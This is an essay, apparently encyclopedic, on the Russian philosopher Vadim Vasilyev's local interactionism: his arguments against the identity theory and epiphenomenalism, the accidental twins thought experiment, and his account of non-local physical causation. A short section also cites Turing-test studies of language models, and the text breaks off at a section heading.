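# Vadim Vasilyev's local interactionism and the causal efficacy of consciousness

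## The problem of mental causation and the views Vasilyev rejects

A thirsty person sees a glass of water and reaches for it. If asked why, she will say she wanted a drink. A physiologist can describe the same movement without mentioning the desire: neurons fire in the brain, impulses travel down the nerves of the arm, and muscles contract. If that description has no gaps, it is unclear what the felt desire contributes. Philosophers call this the problem of mental causation. The version discussed here concerns phenomenal states, or qualia (singular quale), which are mental states considered as they feel from the inside, such as the dryness of thirst or the look of a remembered room.

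Vadim Vasilyev (also spelled Vasiliev), a historian of philosophy at Moscow State University, argues that phenomenal states make a difference to behaviour even though every physical event has a physical cause. He calls this position local interactionism. He set it out in English in *"The Hard Problem of Consciousness" and Two Arguments for Interactionism* (2009). In Russian, he sketched it in his book *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2009) and worked it out in full in a second book, *Consciousness and Things* (2014). Eric Olson, Daniel Stoljar, Colin McGinn, Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett responded to one of his central arguments in an exchange with him, published as *Discussion. Local Natural Supervenience and Causation* (2021).

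Vasilyev grants that wanting water can be treated as a mere disposition to drink when water is at hand, and that such dispositions pose no special puzzle. But he holds that desires also have a qualitative side, and he asks whether that side affects what people do.

### The hard problem

In a 1994 talk at the University of Arizona, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished the "easy problems" of consciousness from "the hard problem". The easy problems concern psychological mechanisms, such as how the eye and brain tell ripe tomatoes from green ones. The hard problem is why and how brain activity gives rise to consciousness at all. An account of how people tell the tomatoes apart would not solve this problem, because it would not explain why red looks like anything to the person seeing it.

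Vasilyev illustrates the difference in a Russian article, *Empirical Studies and Armchair Philosophy of Consciousness* (2024). Someone who finds an unfamiliar yellow unit in a new car engine can explain it by working out that it makes the engine more efficient. They don't need to explain why it is yellow, since an unpainted unit would do the same job. With consciousness, the subjective feel corresponds to the paint, and it is the very thing that needs explaining. Some theorists suggest that qualia are digests of raw sensory data, which the brain's lower-level systems prepare for its higher ones. Even if the brain does need such digests, these theorists still have to show why digests without any feel would not work equally well.

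Vasilyev's answer to the hard problem is that the brain could not produce normal human behaviour without subjective experience. He sees three ways this might be true. Qualia might be the underlying basis of physical properties, an idea Chalmers explored in 1996 and Vasilyev finds bizarre and unsupported. Qualia might be identical with brain processes, as the identity theory holds. Or they might be distinct from physical states and influence them, which is interactionism. Epiphenomenalism is incompatible with all three, since it holds that the brain produces phenomenal states that are distinct from it and have no effect on it or on behaviour.

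### Causal closure and supervenience

Interactionism is unpopular mainly because it seems to conflict with causal closure, the principle that every physical event has a physical cause. If closure holds, the movement of a reaching hand has a chain of physical causes that runs back through muscle contraction, nerve impulse and brain activity to whatever physical event caused that activity. A non-physical desire could enter this chain only by breaking it or by adding a second cause to an event that already had one. Vasilyev is largely unpersuaded by the claim that physics would collapse without closure. He cites David Papineau's finding that experimental physics did not presuppose the principle until the twentieth century, and notes that some interpretations of quantum mechanics give the conscious observer a role. He still accepts closure, for reasons that come from his account of causation.

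The debate also relies on the concept of supervenience, a relation of dependence between sets of properties. One set supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. "Can" may express different kinds of possibility, and Vasilyev uses it for what he calls real possibility, which covers whatever the laws of nature of our world allow. Real possibility is narrower than conceivability. Vasilyev remarks that we can clearly picture people flying like birds without equipment, but such flights would contradict the laws of nature.

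Local supervenience is the thesis that, given the laws of nature, two organisms in the same internal physical state have the same phenomenal states. If a machine copied a woman atom for atom while she was picturing her childhood kitchen, local supervenience would imply that the copy pictures a kitchen that looks just the same. Global supervenience is the thesis that, given the laws of nature, two physically identical worlds contain the same phenomenal states. If global supervenience holds but local supervenience does not, the machine would have to copy the woman's entire physical world to guarantee that her copy has the same mental picture.

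Global supervenience allows cases that local supervenience excludes. Beavitt (2023), in *Vasiliev's 'Consciousness and Things'*, a review of the 2014 book, reports Vasilyev's example of a physical double of himself who lives in the same world but has different mental states. Global supervenience permits this as long as an exact physical copy of the whole world would reproduce the mental difference between the two men.

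Most philosophers of mind accept local supervenience for phenomenal states. In the exchange between Vasilyev and colleagues, Vasilyev lists Jaegwon Kim, Chalmers, McGinn and John Searle among them, and complains that because nearly everyone agrees, few have explained in detail why it should hold. Among his critics, however, McGinn cites empirical evidence that a person's conscious state changes when, and only when, her brain changes, and Frankish notes that brain disease and damage can destroy memories.

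The agreement covers only how mental states feel. Both sides accept that what a state is about may instead depend on the surroundings. Olson notes that a duplicate of him might have states that correspond to his memories of Moscow but are not memories of Moscow, because experiences of the city did not cause them. Local supervenience is compatible with both the identity theory and epiphenomenalism. An identity theorist has to accept it, and an epiphenomenalist can accept it by holding that the laws of nature tie each brain state to a particular feeling.

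### The identity theory

Ullin Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart founded the identity theory in the middle of the twentieth century. On their view, thirst, including the way it feels, is identical to a physical process in the brain. The theory explains why mind and brain vary together, since a thing cannot vary independently of itself, and it needs no extra laws to link the two. Vasilyev concedes that it also removes the problem of mental causation. If the desire for water is a brain process, it moves the arm in whatever way that brain process does, which is compatible with causal closure.

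In *Zombies* (2024), a collection of essays by Anokhin, Besedin and colleagues, Evgeny Loginov considers whether science might one day identify pain with the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as it once identified electric current with the ordered motion of charge carriers. He adds that he knows of no sign that this is happening.

Vasilyev finds the existing criticisms of the identity theory convincing, particularly Saul Kripke's, which Dmitry Ivanov explains in the same collection. If pain is identical to a certain brain process, the two are identical in every possible situation. Yet we seem able to conceive of the pain without the process. The identity theorist may answer that we are conceiving of something else and mistaking it for pain. But what makes a state pain is how it feels, so any state that feels like pain is pain.

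Vasilyev also objects that the identity thesis is not directly verifiable. Ordinary identity claims have observable consequences beyond correlation. In the 2014 version, as Beavitt reports it, the claim that the Morning Star is the Evening Star (both are the planet Venus) implies that an observer who watched the Evening Star without interruption would see it take the place of the Morning Star. A mere correlation between two bodies would give no reason to expect this. The claim that pain is a brain process implies that the two always occur together, but so does the claim that they are distinct and strictly correlated, and Vasilyev can find no further observation that the identity would predict.

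Vasilyev argues that inference to the best explanation makes sense only where it is possible to verify what one infers. This is his answer to the obvious objection that scientists accept identities because they best explain what we observe, whether or not a separate test exists. He imagines two clocks of different construction, in different parts of the world, that keep exactly the same time, though nobody knows how. One could "explain" the synchrony by declaring that they are a single clock, but no one would accept this, since we cannot even imagine how it could be so.

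The verification principle has a poor reputation, and Vasilyev has had to say which version he relies on. A strong version, on which a statement must follow from a finite set of observations, would rule out every general law. A weak version counts a statement as verifiable if it helps to predict an observation that could not be predicted without it. Isaiah Berlin showed that every statement passes this test. Take any statement S, however absurd, and any observation O. We can deduce O from S together with "if S then O", but not from "if S then O" alone. S has therefore helped to predict O and counts as verifiable. A. J. Ayer tried to repair the definition by separating direct from indirect verification, Alonzo Church showed that the repair failed, and Scott Soames later turned the difficulty into a strict theorem. Vasilyev replies that the theorem shows only that any statement can pass as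 *indirectly* verifiable, which is the standard appropriate to abstract theory. He holds that direct verification remains a usable test for claims close to observation, including the claim that pain is identical to a brain process.

Much of the argument depends on that classification, and an identity theorist need not accept it. She can say that mind-brain identity is a theoretical claim, which we should judge by its simplicity and explanatory power. The example of the two clocks also helps Vasilyev less than he supposes. The clocks stand in different places at the same time, which is excellent evidence that they are two, but no such evidence separates a pain from a brain process. Vasilyev can point out that a brain process is publicly observable while a pain is given to only one person, but the dispute is precisely about whether this marks two things or two ways of knowing one thing.

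If the identity theory's lack of consequences beyond the correlation counts against it, the same lack should count against the thesis that pain and brain process are distinct but strictly correlated. Vasilyev's verdict on the identity theory has varied. In 2009 he wrote that an unverifiable identity theory "should be rejected". In 2014 he argued that since the theory is meaningful and not directly verifiable, it must be false. In 2024 he called it an example of the directly unverifiable claims that make a theory speculative. The 2024 verdict is the mildest and the easiest to defend, and it leaves open the possibility that the identity theory is true.

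### Epiphenomenalism

If the identity theory is set aside, Vasilyev sees epiphenomenalism as the only serious alternative to interactionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* repeats T. H. Huxley's 1874 comparison of mental events to a steam whistle that contributes nothing to the work of the locomotive. The view is compatible with causal closure and allows for even the tightest correlation between mind and brain. Alexander Gusev, another contributor to the collection by Anokhin and colleagues, argues that closure makes epiphenomenalism hard to avoid for anyone who takes qualia to be non-physical.

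Critics of epiphenomenalism have relied mainly on three arguments. Vasilyev rejects epiphenomenalism as firmly as they do, but he thinks that all three fail.

The simplest argument against epiphenomenalism appeals to common sense. When I want water and get some, it seems obvious that I do so partly because I want it. The epiphenomenalist replies that experience shows only a correlation between the desire and the movement, which does not establish that one causes the other. A neural process hidden from ordinary experience may produce both, and we take the desire for the cause because we notice it and not the process. Vasilyev adds that the fault lies with philosophers who misinterpret common sense, not with common sense itself.

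This reply shows that everyday experience does not prove that desires cause actions, but not that we should stop believing they do. Gusev thinks the causal role of thirst is too plausible to give up because of a philosophical argument. He uses it as a premise against Chalmers, who argues that we can conceive of zombies, creatures physically identical to us but without phenomenal states. But Gusev's reasoning is of little use to an interactionist, because he combines the premise that thirst moves us with causal closure, which leads him towards the conclusion that thirst is physical.

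For a long time the main philosophical objection to epiphenomenalism was that if consciousness had no effects, it could not help an animal survive, so natural selection could not favour it and it could not have evolved. Karl Popper, in a section headed *Epiphenomenalism*, called an argument along these lines decisive. Vasilyev disagrees, because the argument assumes that every lasting trait is useful. A mutation may produce a useful trait together with a neutral one that natural selection does not act on. Blood is red because of the haemoglobin that carries oxygen, and the colour could have persisted without helping any of our ancestors. Consciousness could likewise have evolved as a by-product of the brain mechanisms that produce adaptive behaviour. This reply shows only that a useless consciousness could have evolved, but that is all the epiphenomenalist needs to block the objection.

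The remaining argument concerns knowledge of one's own mind. If consciousness has no effect on behaviour, then what we say and write about it does not depend on its existence. We would produce the same sentences about the taste of coffee if coffee tasted of nothing. Our supposed knowledge of consciousness would then not derive from it, and consciousness would be unknowable, yet we plainly know something about it. Chalmers, who is not an epiphenomenalist but thinks the view defensible, replies that this argument depends on a causal theory of knowledge, on which we can know a thing only if it has affected us. That theory may hold for tables and planets, but it does not follow that it holds for experiences, which we may know directly, just by having them.

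Robert Kirk has tried to rule this out. He describes a zombie with pictures on the soles of its feet that exactly parallel Kirk's own visual qualia. The zombie obviously has no intimate knowledge of these pictures, and Kirk concludes that we would know causally idle qualia no better. Vasilyev rejects the analogy, arguing that qualia, unlike the pictures, include a relation to a subject.

This is the least settled of the three disputes. William Robinson has defended epiphenomenalism against the self-stultification objection for decades, often by arguing that rival theories fare no better. *Self-Stultification Objection* (2014) tries to shift the burden of proof back onto him, while Strøm-Hansen (2021), in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*, calls the objection one of the strongest against the view but sides with Robinson. Immediate knowledge does seem to secure the epiphenomenalist's claim to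 know that she is thirsty, but it does less to explain why she says so, since her theory holds that the thirst played no part in causing her to speak.

Vasilyev also thinks an epiphenomenalist could easily answer any experimental objection by citing Benjamin Libet's work on the timing of conscious decisions. In his view, then, epiphenomenalism survives the usual objections. It also has an advantage over interactionism, since it never conflicts with causal closure. To refute it, an interactionist has to find a weakness that the standard arguments missed. Vasilyev offers two candidates: our belief that other people have minds, and the possibility that physically identical people with different pasts would have different memories.

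## Vasilyev's two arguments against epiphenomenalism

Vasilyev set out both arguments in 2009. He considered the argument from other minds only relatively new, but hoped to strengthen it. He hoped the other argument, which he later called the accidental twins argument, was conclusive.

### Other minds

Vasilyev traces our belief that other people have feelings to an inference from behaviour. I drink when I feel thirsty, so when I see someone else gulp down a glass of water, I conclude that she was thirsty too. Interactionists can accept this reasoning because they hold that thirst helps to cause drinking, which makes drinking evidence of thirst. If thirst contributes nothing to drinking, it is less clear why seeing someone drink should be evidence of how she feels.

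The epiphenomenalist can again appeal to a brain process that produces both the thirst and the drinking. Someone without the thirst would also lack the process, and so would not drink. Sven Walter's entry on epiphenomenalism in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an inference from behaviour to its cause in the brain, and from there to the feeling. Walter thinks it no less reliable than the interactionist's inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, arguing that it is safer to infer similar effects from similar causes than the other way round, because very different causes can have very similar effects. This inference doesn't require neuroscience, since we can all see that human bodies are much alike.

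Vasilyev questions whether I can know that the process behind my thirst is also the one behind my drinking. My consciousness might come from some other brain activity that other people lack, even though they drink just as I do. Common-sense reasoning doesn't draw on experimental data about this, so he thinks the epiphenomenalist can appeal only to simplicity. She can say that a world where one law links brains to feelings in everybody is more uniform than one where the link holds only in me.

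Vasilyev replies that simplicity favours the opposite conclusion. If feelings have no effects, other people's feelings explain nothing about what they do. A world in which I alone am conscious would look the same to me and would contain billions fewer minds. Believing in those other minds would be "a waste of ontological material". I could still treat people as if they had beliefs and desires, because this helps me predict their behaviour. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and we take it towards a chess computer without supposing that the computer really wants to win. Vasilyev concludes that epiphenomenalism turns other people and animals into zombies, which contradicts common sense.

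Vasilyev measures simplicity by the number of minds, while the epiphenomenalist measures it by the number of laws and exceptions to them. When we generalise from what we have observed to what we have not, uniform laws usually matter more than having fewer things. Cosmologists assume that there are galaxies too far away for their light ever to reach us. We don't need those galaxies to explain anything we see, and a universe without them would contain far fewer things, but it would be a strange coincidence if matter ran out exactly at the limit of our view. It would be the same sort of coincidence if a law gave feelings to only one human brain among billions of similar ones. Accepting other minds also doesn't commit the epiphenomenalist to a new kind of thing, since she already believes in her own.

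Vasilyev could object that the epiphenomenalist's law rests on a single case. She has observed the connection between a brain and a feeling only in herself, and Walter notes that inductions from one instance are notoriously problematic. But an interactionist has the same difficulty, because she too has felt only her own thirst. Vasilyev's accidental twins argument makes the difficulty worse, because it assumes that identical events can have different causes. The more widely this holds, the less we can learn about the causes of people's behaviour by watching them.

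I think the epiphenomenalist has the stronger case here. Even if she did not, Vasilyev would have shown only that she has no reason to believe in other minds, and they might still exist. His argument also assumes that an interactionist does need other minds to explain what people do. That is true only if people's brains cannot explain their behaviour by themselves, which is what Vasilyev tries to prove with the accidental twins.

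### The accidental twins

Accidental twins are people, not necessarily related, who happen to be in exactly the same physical state but reached it in different ways. Vasilyev's example of the behaviour involved is a choice between juice and Coke, to which we can add two people, Anna and Vera. Anna spent her childhood summers drinking fresh apple juice in her grandmother's orchard, while Vera spent hers drinking Coke at a seaside cinema. At noon today, their brains and bodies happen to be identical down to the last atom, and each is standing at a table with a glass of juice and a glass of Coke.

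Vasilyev and colleagues' version, applied to Anna and Vera, follows. "Can" and "possible" refer throughout to real possibility, which is what the laws of nature allow.

1. Qualitatively identical local events can have qualitatively different causes.
2. The state of a person's brain and body at a given moment is a complex local event. Anna and Vera can therefore have reached the same state by different paths.
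3. Episodic memory, which is memory of events in one's own life, tends to reflect one's past.
4. Anna and Vera would therefore tend to have different memories, so it is possible for physically identical people to have different memories.
5. Episodic memories are phenomenal states, so local supervenience is false.
6. People's behaviour tends to correlate with their phenomenal states.
7. Anna and Vera would therefore probably behave differently.
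8. Since they are physically identical, the difference in their behaviour must be due to the difference in their phenomenal states. Phenomenal states therefore affect behaviour.

In 2009 Vasilyev argued directly from premises about causes, memory and behaviour to the conclusion that mental states affect what we do. The 2021 version argues separately against local supervenience and epiphenomenalism, so a reader can accept one argument and still question the other.

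Everyday examples support the premise about causes. You can break a cup in the same way with your left hand or your right, and a billiard ball may roll because another ball struck it or because the table fell over. Since these things happen, the laws of nature must allow them. Vasilyev also compares an event to a vector, which can be the sum of many different sets of vectors.

Some philosophers, including Hume, have nevertheless held that identical events must have identical causes. Vasilyev replies using J. L. Mackie's definition of a cause, from *The Cement of the Universe* (1974), as a necessary, or "non-redundant", part of a sufficient condition for an event. Suppose that a knock from my left hand, the brittleness of the china and the hardness of the floor are together enough to break a cup. The knock is a non-redundant part of this condition, because the china and the floor would not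 have broken the cup without it. But the cup could have broken without that knock, since a knock from my right hand would have completed another sufficient condition. Similarly, Anna's summers in the orchard can belong to one sufficient condition for her present physical state, and Vera's summers at the cinema to a different one for the same state.

A brain is far more complicated than a broken cup, and Anna and Vera have to match exactly. Vasilyev allows that the range of possible causes may shrink as we describe an event in more detail, and he restricts the premise to local events because a complete description would have to include the whole world. Such a match would be extremely improbable, but his argument requires only that no law of nature forbids it.

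The premise about memory is also modest. Vasilyev knows that people misremember, and he does not hold that every difference in the past shows up in memory. If Anna's grandmother had bought her trees from another nursery, Anna might remember her summers just as she does now. When colleagues raised such cases, he replied that he needs only some cases in which different pasts come with different memories. Anna and Vera are an example, since Anna can picture rows of apple trees and Vera a dark hall with a bright screen.

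Critics have concentrated on the step that combines these premises, some questioning its logic and others its account of memory. Richard Swinburne worried instead that if nothing in Anna's brain distinguishes her from Vera, the orchard seems to be acting directly on Anna's memory across many years. Vasilyev answered that one thing can depend on another without being its effect, as when the dependence is logical. He added that Anna's memories may still depend strictly on physical states, as long as these include states outside her brain.

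Vasilyev connects memories to the choice of a drink by noting that memories supply the objects of our desires. Because of their different summers, Anna wants juice and Vera wants Coke. People generally take the drink they want. An epiphenomenalist would normally explain this correlation between desire and choice by a common cause in the brain, but Anna and Vera have the same brain processes. If Anna reaches for the juice and Vera for the Coke, nothing in their brains can account for the difference, so Vasilyev attributes it to their desires.

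However, he passes over another candidate, the difference between Anna's and Vera's pasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a storm might not have occurred if the barometer had not fallen, yet the barometer does not cause the storm. Similarly, Anna's past, or some physical fact outside her body, could cause both her desire and her movement. Vasilyev cannot dismiss this possibility, because he accepts causal closure. Whether the desire still contributes anything depends on his view of causation.

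### Could the twins behave alike?

An epiphenomenalist might accept that Anna and Vera have different desires but still insist that they will reach for the same glass. If their brain state sends the hand towards the juice, Vera will take the juice even though she wants Coke.

Vasilyev replies by asking us to imagine trillions of our physical twins, all with different histories. If the epiphenomenalist's hypothesis were true, the twins would want different things but all behave the same way, so desire and behaviour would not correlate among them. They do correlate in us and in most people around us. Vasilyev sees nothing special about us that could explain this, since the paths that led to our present states are "no more natural" than those of the twins. The correlation in us would therefore be "something like a miracle" if the hypothesis were true.

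This reply works only if all possible histories are equally probable, and they are not. An epiphenomenalist can say that the summers in the orchard gave Anna her memories and also shaped her brain so that she reaches for the juice. Her desire and her behaviour agree because both result from the same past, and the same is true of nearly everyone. Vera is an exception because her brain came to seek juice despite a childhood full of Coke. We can imagine trillions of Veras, just as we can imagine countless ways for the wind to make a mark in the sand that looks exactly like a footprint, but it is unsurprising that nearly all such marks come from feet.

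Vasilyev would have to show why improbable histories should count as much as ordinary ones. His reply also fails against an epiphenomenalist who accepts local supervenience. Such an epiphenomenalist holds that Anna and Vera want the same drink, because they have the same brain state, and that they will both reach for it.

### Machines and exact simulation

In a footnote to the 2009 paper, Vasilyev wrote that if he is right about the twins, consciousness allows people to take account of their individual histories even when two histories have led to the same physical state. He thought this could be a big adaptive advantage. A purely mechanical system's behaviour depends only on its current physical state, so two identical robots would choose the same drink even if their pasts differed, while Anna and Vera would probably choose differently. Vasilyev inferred that no purely mechanical system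 can simulate human behaviour exactly. He also rejected what the philosopher Owen Flanagan calls conscious inessentialism, the view that any intelligent activity could in principle take place without consciousness.

Vasilyev applied the point to John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man still understands no Chinese, so a computer running a program need not understand anything either. Searle did not dispute that the room could produce the answers, but Vasilyev did. He wrote that the room "simply cannot work" because it could not give a reasonable answer to a question like "What time is it now?"

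The example shows less than Vasilyev needs. A fixed book of rules cannot contain the right answer, because the answer changes while the question stays the same, but the man could consult a clock, which is a mechanical device. A machine can also store and use records of its past, since they are part of its current state. The only differences in history it could not respond to are those that left no physical trace in it, and the sole reason to think that people can respond to such differences is the accidental twins argument itself.

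Machines have become good at imitating people in conversation. In Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), judges exchanged messages with a person and an AI system simultaneously for five minutes, then said which was the person. They picked the language model GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its instructions described a character to play, and 36% when they did not. Questions about the weather, which, like questions about the time, depend on current circumstances, were among the least effective ways of spotting the machine. Models also passed in fifteen-minute conversations, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. These results are evidence against Vasilyev's remark that the Chinese Room could not work, at least for short conversations. They do not refute his claim about exact simulation, because a machine can pass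 for human without doing what any particular person would have done. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues came closer to that standard in *Who are you?* (2026), testing a system that imitated one of the researchers, with his friends as judges. The friends picked the real man in 13 of 20 rounds, too few to tell whether they did better than chance. Even if the machine had fooled them every time, this would have shown only that it wrote messages he might plausibly have sent. A direct test of Vasilyev's claim would need two physically identical people with different pasts.

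## Local interactionism and the view of causation behind it

Anna's brain is in the same state as Vera's, yet Vasilyev expects Anna to take the juice and Vera the Coke, because they want different things. He thinks this doesn't violate causal closure, though it seems to, and his reasoning starts from Hume and Kant.

### Hume, Kant and natural beliefs

Someone who puts a kettle on the stove expects the water to boil because it has always boiled before. David Hume argued that all reasoning about matters of fact follows this pattern and presupposes that the future will conform to the past. We cannot give up this belief, even though we cannot prove it. We can imagine without contradiction that nature will change its course tomorrow, and any argument from past experience already assumes that the future will conform to the past. We likewise cannot give up the belief that every event has a cause.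 As Beavitt reports from the 2014 book, we all hold it, though neither reason nor experience can verify it.

Immanuel Kant argued that the mind follows its own rules to assemble raw sensations into the experience of objects. If one of those rules orders events as causes and effects, then anything we could experience must have a cause, whatever may be true of things beyond experience. Vasilyev, who wrote his first dissertation on this part of Kant's philosophy, thinks the proof fails because Kant did not show that the objects of possible experience have to match our basic concepts.

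Vasilyev therefore asks only how we must picture things. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, had approached this question by describing the structures of consciousness as they appear on reflection. Vasilyev thinks description alone leaves our natural beliefs ambiguous, so he adds inference. In what he calls a "phenomenological deduction", he starts from descriptions of these beliefs and proves that one of them involves another. He concludes that anyone who expects the future to conform to the past is committed to believing that every physical event has a physical cause, not that every physical event does have one. In 2024 he compared the method to geometry, where we could arrive at something like Pythagoras' theorem by measuring triangles, but it is easier to prove it.

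This makes the theory more modest than it first appears. Vasilyev suspects that our natural beliefs have an evolutionary origin, and a belief can be useful and unavoidable but still false. Even a flawless deduction would not show that the world is as we have to picture it. Vasilyev accepts this when he writes that we cannot know how things really are, but he ends the 2014 book more boldly, saying that common sense informs us about reality.

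Vasilyev wants to resolve an apparent contradiction between two natural beliefs, that other people are conscious and that every event has a cause. If his argument from other minds is right, the first belief commits us to believing that other people's feelings influence what they do. But he thinks the second commits us to believing that behaviour has purely physical causes.

### What counts as a cause

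Beavitt reports that in the 2014 book Vasilyev defines the cause of an event as a minimally sufficient event. An event A is the cause of C if it meets two conditions. First, C follows whenever A recurs in our world, whatever the surroundings. Second, if A lacked any one of its components, C would not follow unless another cause of C were present.

Suppose a ball starts to roll because another ball hits it. The complete cause includes both the blow and the first ball's freedom to move, since a ball glued to the floor would have stayed where it was. Vasilyev calls these components of the cause. Many components belong to a stable background, but sometimes we can pick out an "active" one, such as the blow, that brings a noticeable change.

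Under Mackie's definition, the blow is a cause in its own right because it is a necessary part of a sufficient condition, whereas under the 2014 definition it is only a component of a cause. The difference hardly matters for billiard balls, but it affects whether desires count as causes.

### From conformity to closure

Vasilyev outlined his derivation of closure in 2009. Suppose a woman believes that the future will conform to the past but denies closure. She must allow that a physical event outside her body, such as a stranger's arm going up, might not be necessarily connected with any earlier physical event. If the physical situation that preceded the gesture recurs, she has no reason to expect the gesture again, because nothing in that situation made it happen.

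If she appealed to a mental cause, such as the stranger's wish to hail a taxi, she would be unable to reason from the past to the future. She cannot observe other people's wishes, and she cannot infer them from the physical situation, since the accidental twins argument implies that the same physical state can accompany different wishes. Yet she reasons from the past to the future all the time and cannot help doing so. Vasilyev concludes that her belief in conformity already includes a belief in closure, at least for events outside her body. Once she accepts that other people's movements have physical causes, it is reasonable for her to think the same of her own.

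Vasilyev admitted that this argument needed more detail, and he assumed closure for the rest of the 2009 paper. The argument is weakest where it moves from a gap in physical causation to the collapse of all prediction. Nobody can predict when a given radium atom will decay, and on the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing in its earlier state determines when it will. Physicists still predict very accurately what share of a sample will decay in a year. Reasoning about the future requires dependable patterns, and these can exist even if some individual events have no sufficient physical cause. People also predict each other's behaviour quite well by guessing at wishes they cannot see.

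Vasilyev could reply that the atom's instability is a physical cause of its decay, even though it does not determine when the atom decays. But closure in this weaker sense would not imply that anything physical determines which glass Anna takes, and his next step depends on that claim.

### A physical cause outside the brain

If closure holds, Anna's reaching for the juice has a physical cause. Her brain state cannot be the whole cause, because under the 2014 definition a cause produces its effect whenever it recurs, and the same brain state recurs in Vera, who reaches for the Coke. Since the twins' bodies also match, part of the physical cause must lie outside Anna's body. Vasilyev calls this non-local physical causation.

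He can say this because he denies local supervenience but keeps global supervenience. Dmitry Volkov, co-director of the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies, illustrates this with a perfect copy of Munch's *The Scream*. The copy is as beautiful as the original, because beauty depends on the painted surface, but it is worth far less, because value also depends on who painted the picture and when. Two identical canvases can therefore differ in value, though not if the worlds they belong to are also identical. On Vasilyev's view, memories and desires are like the painting's value in this respect.

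Beavitt sets out the 2014 book's argument for global supervenience. Suppose that other people's mental states could vary while the physical world stayed the same. Since mental states correlate with past events and with behaviour, the physical world as we now find it could have come about, and could continue, in several ways. According to Vasilyev, the belief in conformity requires us to think that it has only one path. He concludes that we have to accept global supervenience, and with it lawlike relations between the mental and the physical. By 2024 he was less definite, and listed whether phenomenal states supervene on the physical among the questions that needed further work.

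Vasilyev has never identified the outside facts. Anna's summers in the orchard are over, and he wants to avoid saying that events which no longer exist act on the present. He proposes that something in the present stands in for them. This may be Anna's memories or physical features that distinguish a world with her past from a world with Vera's. The stumps of her grandmother's trees might be an example. In the 2021 exchange, Vasilyev and colleagues considered twins who live in the same world. He suggested that the physical causes are "somehow connected" with the twins' different locations, but conceded that it is not immediately clear what kind of properties these causes are.

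This is a large gap. A painting's value can depend on distant facts because those facts do not have to move the canvas. Anna's hand does move, so at some moment after noon her neurons must start to behave differently from Vera's. A distant object ordinarily affects a brain by sending it something, such as light or sound. We can suppose that Anna's and Vera's rooms are also alike, so that both women receive the same signals. The tree stumps would then have to influence Anna's neurons without anything passing between them.

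### Desires as conditions of physical causation

Vasilyev agrees that we have no general evidence for non-local causes. He argues that if such causes do not operate everywhere, they must operate only under some condition. Cases like Anna's differ from others in that a private mental state accompanies the behaviour and correlates with it, and he finds it plausible that this state is the condition. On this view, the facts about the orchard can help to move Anna's hand only because she wants juice.

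Vasilyev calls mental states, such as the desire in this example, "necessary ontological conditions" of non-local physical causation rather than links in the causal chain. If the orchard facts produced the desire and the desire then moved the hand, the immediate cause of the movement would be non-physical and closure would fail.

In 2024 Vasilyev explained the idea by comparing phenomenal states to physical constants. A cup falls because someone lets go of it. The gravitational constant helps determine how fast it falls, but is not a further event between the release and the crash. Phenomenal states, he suggests, likewise shape the series of physical causes behind a piece of behaviour, so that one physical event rather than another causes the movement. The comparison shows that something can matter to a causal process without being a step in it. But a constant is the same everywhere, and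 nothing that happens to the cup changes it. Anna's desire for juice comes and goes, and Vasilyev thinks it very likely that her brain produces it, so it is much more like an event than a constant.

Vasilyev also uses local interactionism to develop his answer to the hard problem. He holds that brains need subjective experience to produce normal human behaviour because, without it, non-local physical causes would not operate. He also sees the start of an answer to how the brain gives rise to experience. If we looked only at the local physical facts, a conscious brain would seem to behave in a partly undetermined way, and whatever mechanism produces consciousness should have something to do with this incompleteness. Vasilyev notes that his solution revives Chalmers's 1996 idea that mental states are conditions of physical causation, without the claim that they underlie all physical properties.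 He does not claim to explain why experiences have their particular character, such as the taste of juice, but he thinks we can make progress on why experience exists at all before we know this.

Vasilyev's objection to the theory that qualia are digests of sensory data also applies to his own theory. One can ask why a condition for non-local causation has to feel like anything. An unfelt state of Anna's that correlated with her past and behaviour might serve equally well. His argument gives a reason to connect the condition with her desire, but it does not show that non-local causation depends on how the desire feels.

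### Epiphenomenalism on a global scale

If the physical world as a whole contains a sufficient cause of everything Anna does, her desire may seem to have no more effect on her actions than the steam whistle has on the locomotive in Huxley's analogy. Vasilyev answers by distinguishing causal efficacy, which is being a cause, from causal relevance, which is being a condition without which a cause would not produce its effect. When he considers the world as a whole, he claims only that phenomenal states are causally relevant.

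Beavitt explains how this differs from overdetermination, where an event has two causes, each sufficient without the other. Two marksmen who hit the same target overdetermine its fall, because either bullet would have been enough. Non-local physical causes would not produce Anna's movement without her desire. Vasilyev argues that they are still sufficient for the movement, because global supervenience guarantees that the desire is present whenever all the physical facts are.

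That guarantee makes it hard to say what relevance adds. An ordinary epiphenomenalist can agree that Anna would not have taken the juice without wanting it, because the physical facts behind the desire would then have been different too. Vasilyev has to mean that she would not have taken it if the desire had been missing and the physical facts had stayed the same. But global supervenience makes that situation impossible under the laws of nature, and in every situation those laws allow, Vasilyev and a global epiphenomenalist expect exactly the same behaviour. Vasilyev rejected the identity theory because it predicts nothing beyond a strict correlation between pain and brain process, and his distinction between a relevant desire and an idle one seems open to the same objection.

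His best reply is that we would have no grounds for believing in non-local causes of behaviour without local mental states accompanying them. In 2009 he even suggested that, if anything here is epiphenomenal, we might be inclined to think it is the non-local physical facts. This fits his method, which concerns what we are entitled to believe. But what we need in order to believe in a cause may not be what the cause needs in order to operate. Smoke may be our only reason to believe there is a fire behind a hill, but the fire would still burn without the smoke.

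Vasilyev may also be conceding too much when he denies that desires are causes. On his account, Anna's brain state is not enough to make her take the juice, but her brain state and her desire together are. The desire is then a necessary part of a sufficient condition, which makes it a cause by Mackie's definition. Kroedel (2019), in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, defends the principle that one event causes a later one if the later one would not have happened without it, and this principle also makes the desire a cause. This need not conflict with closure, because the principle that every physical event has a physical cause does not rule out other causes. Vasilyev would have to give up his stronger claim that behaviour has only physical causes, but his interactionism would no longer depend on the distinction between relevance and efficacy.

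### What counts as local

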